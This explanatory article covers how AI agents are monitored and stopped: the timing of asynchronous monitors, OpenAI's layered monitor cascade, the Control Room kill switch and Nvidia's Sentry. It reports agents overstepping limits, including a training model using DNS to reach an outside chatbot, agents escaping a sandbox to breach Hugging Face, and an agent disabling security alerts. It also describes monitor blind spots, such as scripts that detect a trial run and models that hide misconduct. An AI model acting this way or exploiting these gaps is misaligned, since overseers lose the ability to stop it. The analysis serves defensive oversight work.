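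The model's predictions of a command's effects were a poor substitute for observing them. In a version of Caper outside Claude Code, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it relied on predictions and 1.0% when it saw the actual effects. Harm was low in both cases, at 3.9% with predictions and 7.8% with observed effects. When it had only predictions, the model remained uncertain and blocked most commands, harmful or not.

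Seeing the effects didn't lengthen the review either. The median approval took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it, and the slowest 5% took more than 6.4 seconds with it and more than 11.4 without it. The trial run added about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. A monitor with a few seconds to check a shell command would therefore probably do better to run the command in a snapshot than to reason longer about its text.

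Caper can undo changes to its own copy of the workspace, but not a message sent to an outside server or a deletion in a remote database, so it disables the network. A script may also behave differently on another run, or detect the trial and wait for the real run. Wu, Chen and colleagues evaluated their own system and did not test it against an adversary who knew about it. In the shared folder example, a trial run would show which files the command deletes, but the monitor would still need to find out whose they are.

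## Systems in use: monitors that watch while the agent works

OpenAI's internal monitors are mostly asynchronous, so a verdict is useful only if it arrives in time to prevent harm. An operator can estimate in advance whether such a monitor is fast enough for a given kind of harm by adding up the delays between the first sign of trouble and the moment the agent stops.

### The time condition

Suppose an agent takes a step that a check could recognise as harmful, and T is the time from that step until nobody can undo the damage. The monitor prevents the damage only if

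w + r + a + h + s < T

Here w is the wait until the next check, r is the length of the review, a is the time the alert takes to reach a person, h is the time that person takes to decide, and s is the time it takes to stop the agent.

If a monitor checks an agent every 30 minutes, and then needs two minutes to review its actions, one to alert someone, ten to get a decision and one to stop the agent, it would stop the agent 14 to 44 minutes after a harmful action. That would be soon enough if the agent needed several hours to do serious damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a half-hourly check would have had a one in 200 chance of even starting in that time.

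A check that misses the problem lengthens w, because the agent keeps working until the next check. If each check catches 70% of harmful runs and the errors are independent, 9% of harmful runs escape when there is time for two checks, and fewer than 1% escape when there is time for four. However, repeated checks by one model are seldom independent.

Operators can also lengthen T. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter. An agent needs time to get past each barrier, and its attempts give the monitor something to detect. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Timing the successful attempts would give OpenAI a rough estimate of T.

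### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system built as a cascade of four layers. The table combines the accounts by NDTV Profit and Diario TI, in *OpenAI*.

| Layer | What triggers it | What it reads | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Monitored activity, except frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic | The model's internal activity | Before the other layers |
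| 1. Model reviewer | A flag from a probe, or random selection; all activity from the two exempt workloads | The recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the context the agent had when it acted | For the exempt workloads, after each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free space |
| 2. Investigative agent | A flag from the reviewer | The agent's full history; it can also run code in an isolated environment | After the flag |
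| 3. Wider automated investigation | A case from a sensitive workload, such as an evaluation or a training run | Network logs, system telemetry and records of earlier incidents | Before the system decides whether to alert a person |

A turn can include many tool calls, so a check at the end of each turn may come late. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes for frontier reinforcement learning and Codex. The check at each summary is probably there because a summary drops detail and the reviewer sees only what the agent sees, but the investigative agent can read the earlier transcripts.

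Layer 2 has two kinds of investigator. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Only the security investigator has to meet the time condition, so the alignment investigator can deliberate for much longer.

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. Published tests of activation probes suggest that they can still miss a lot, and OpenAI is still evaluating whether its own probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

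Suppose the probes clear a million sessions and the reviewer receives a random sample of 50,000 of them. If it finds three real problems, the best estimate is that the probes missed about 60, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 175. The estimate also leaves out any problem the reviewer can't recognise. The sample takes a lot of computation too. If the probes flagged 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's did, the sample would raise the share of traffic the reviewer receives from 5.5% to 10.2%.

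Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which probably means they would flag too much of this work to reduce the reviewer's load much. If they flagged 80% of it, for example, they would save at most a fifth of the reviews, and most of the harmful actions they wrongly cleared would go unreviewed.

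In August, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Probes use very little compute, so the language models in the later monitoring layers presumably account for almost all of it.

OpenAI monitors asynchronously partly for speed and partly because a model that earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore keeps the sample and leaves the reward unchanged. Blocking safeguards also limit what researchers can learn about how a model would act without them, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out.

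### Pausing before the investigation ends

The most suspicious cases pass through the most layers of review, so they take the longest to judge. Because an asynchronous monitor lets the agent keep working during review, the agents that most need stopping have the most time to act before a final verdict.

One remedy is to pause the agent as soon as an early layer has good grounds for suspicion, then investigate. OpenAI's system can do this for some critical alerts. In the running example, each second of delay adds 0.1 to the loss and a harmful action adds 1,000. A ten-minute pause adds 60, so it is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise have more than a 6% chance of doing harm in that time. For an unattended training run, where nobody is waiting for an answer, the penalty for delay is probably lower, so the threshold should be lower too.

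An automatic pause also removes a and h from the time condition. A person still has to decide what happens next, but the agent can't act while they decide. OpenAI uses a monitor like this for long-running sessions. It reads the whole course of the agent's work, and when it raises an alarm, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

An automatic pause matters most in deployments outside OpenAI, where the company's reviewers do not routinely see flagged cases. Where these deployments support automatic intervention, the monitoring system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can also send alerts to their own security teams, but without a pause, the agent could keep working until someone on the team read the alert.

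### The alert of 20 September

On 20 September 2026, a model in training used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to get a reply from an outside chatbot, although its environment should have had no internet access. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

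| Event | Time | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives an outside reply | 09:50 | – |
| The monitor raises a top-priority alert | 10:02 | 12 |
| A person acknowledges the alert | 10:05 | 3 |
| The run ends | 12:34 | 149 |

The response took 164 minutes, and 91% of that came after a person had seen the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Staff eventually shut it down manually.

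A faster monitor could have saved at most 12 minutes. If the investigator had taken five more minutes to reach its verdict, the total would have risen by only 3%. When people and shutdown procedures account for most of the delay, an operator can give an asynchronous monitor plenty of time to deliberate, especially if a better-supported alert would help the person decide.

Under a policy announced in August, OpenAI halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This fail-closed default protects people only if the mechanism that carries it out works. Had it stopped the September run, the run would have ended at about 10:32, two hours earlier than it did.

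Even a perfect response would have come too late for the first message, which had left OpenAI's network before the monitor raised its alert.

The alert can also fail. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. The term a in the time condition then has no upper limit, however good the monitor's verdict. The route from monitor to responder needs to be one the agent cannot interfere with.

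### A replay of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No misalignment monitor was running on that evaluation when the incident began, so w had no limit.

OpenAI has since replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the real incident. According to The Tribune, OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach external services.

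The arithmetic supports this for the Hugging Face breach. If the response to the alert had been as slow as in September, the agents would have stopped about three hours after their escape, with about 27 hours to spare. There was less time to protect OpenAI's own research environment, where the agents gained further access before they reached Hugging Face.

However, OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after the incident, so it was testing them on a case it had already learned from. The agents in a recording also can't react to being watched or stopped. The result is therefore good evidence that the present system recognises this sequence of events, but weaker evidence that it would recognise the next one. The 30 hours also depended on how long these agents needed to find a way into another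 company, and more capable agents may need less.

### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a central service for stopping model workloads in its research infrastructure. It halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. In the time condition, this figure covers only s, because it excludes the time taken to reach the decision.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the mechanism:

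1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The engine then refuses the job's requests.

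The stop therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code obeying it. Research code changes often and differs between projects, but all of it has to go through a few similar inference engines.

The delay comes from caching. The engines handle so many requests that they reuse a recent permission for a short time. Suppose an engine keeps each permission for 30 seconds and a job sends 20 requests a second. The engine checks with Control Room once instead of 600 times. But if the order to stop arrives one second after a renewal, the job can continue for another 29 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. That would require either many more checks or a way to cancel stored permissions immediately.

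A monitor that can order the stop also removes the human delay. In September, an automatic stop at the alert would have ended the run's access to the model within 13 minutes of the outside reply, rather than 164. False alarms would then stop jobs too, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not published how often this happens. OpenAI has not published independent measurements of the delay either.

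CIOL adds that the underlying research process may keep running after the stop, though without further output from the model. If an agent has already started a script that deletes files one by one, cutting off the model would not necessarily stop the script. To prevent that harm, an operator also has to suspend the machine running the script or withdraw its access to the files.

If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engines deny all requests. Failing closed in this way makes sense for research because an interrupted experiment can usually resume, and OpenAI has built the service to keep working when other systems fail. But this default applies only when Control Room fails. If the monitor fails, Control Room receives no order to stop, and every job keeps its permission unless another safeguard stops it. A system that fails closed throughout would also withdraw permission from any job whose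 monitor had not reported for some time.

### Nvidia's Sentry

The chip maker Nvidia announced a much faster kind of intervention in September 2026. Its Sentry system runs on a separate processor between the agent and its model, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). The agent can't switch it off by changing the software on its own machine. According to Gulf News, Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to cross its software boundary.

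Sentry can be this fast because it enforces fixed policies, and the deliberation was done when those policies were written. A gateway compares each of the agent's network requests with preset rules, and another component inspects the memory of the environment the agent runs in. The agent doesn't have to wait for the next check, a written argument or a person's decision.

NVIDIA (2026) also mentions specialised AI models that can classify an agent's communications and detect changes in its behaviour. Such a model either adds its running time to every request or runs alongside the agent and has to meet the time condition. The claim of milliseconds is therefore best read as applying to rule enforcement.

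Nvidia's milliseconds and OpenAI's 35 seconds measure different things. OpenAI's figure starts only after a monitor or a person has judged that something is wrong, and in September that judgement took at least 12 minutes. Sentry applies rules without making that judgement. It could stop an agent from contacting a server outside an approved list, but if the policy lets the agent delete files on a shared volume, Sentry would not stop it from deleting another team's folder. The operator could forbid all deletions on the volume, but this would also block harmless ones.

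### What each speed can prevent

The table compares the three kinds of stop by the harms they are fast enough to prevent.

| Kind of stop | Delay | Harm it can prevent | Harm it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, as in Sentry | Milliseconds, by Nvidia's account | Access to a forbidden server or file | A permitted action with a harmful result |
| Automatic stop on a monitor's order | Up to 35 seconds, plus the wait and the review | Damage that builds up over tens of minutes, such as an agent working through many accounts | The first message sent or the first file destroyed |
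| Stop after a human decision | 164 minutes in September; about 45 if the 30-minute limit works | An intrusion that takes many hours; a change that somebody can still reverse | Anything that becomes permanent within minutes |

Payments, messages to outsiders and deletions without a recoverable copy become permanent within seconds, so the wait for the next check alone can exceed T. A fast gateway can refuse the harmful cases if a simple rule can identify them. If identifying them takes judgement, as with a payment to an approved supplier for the wrong amount, the action has to wait for a blocking monitor such as auto mode, or for a person.

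The delete command on the shared volume could belong in either group. If the storage keeps deleted files for 48 hours, as Railway now does, a response as slow as the one in September would still leave about 45 hours to restore the folder. If the storage doesn't keep deleted files, the monitor has to check whose folder it is before the command runs.
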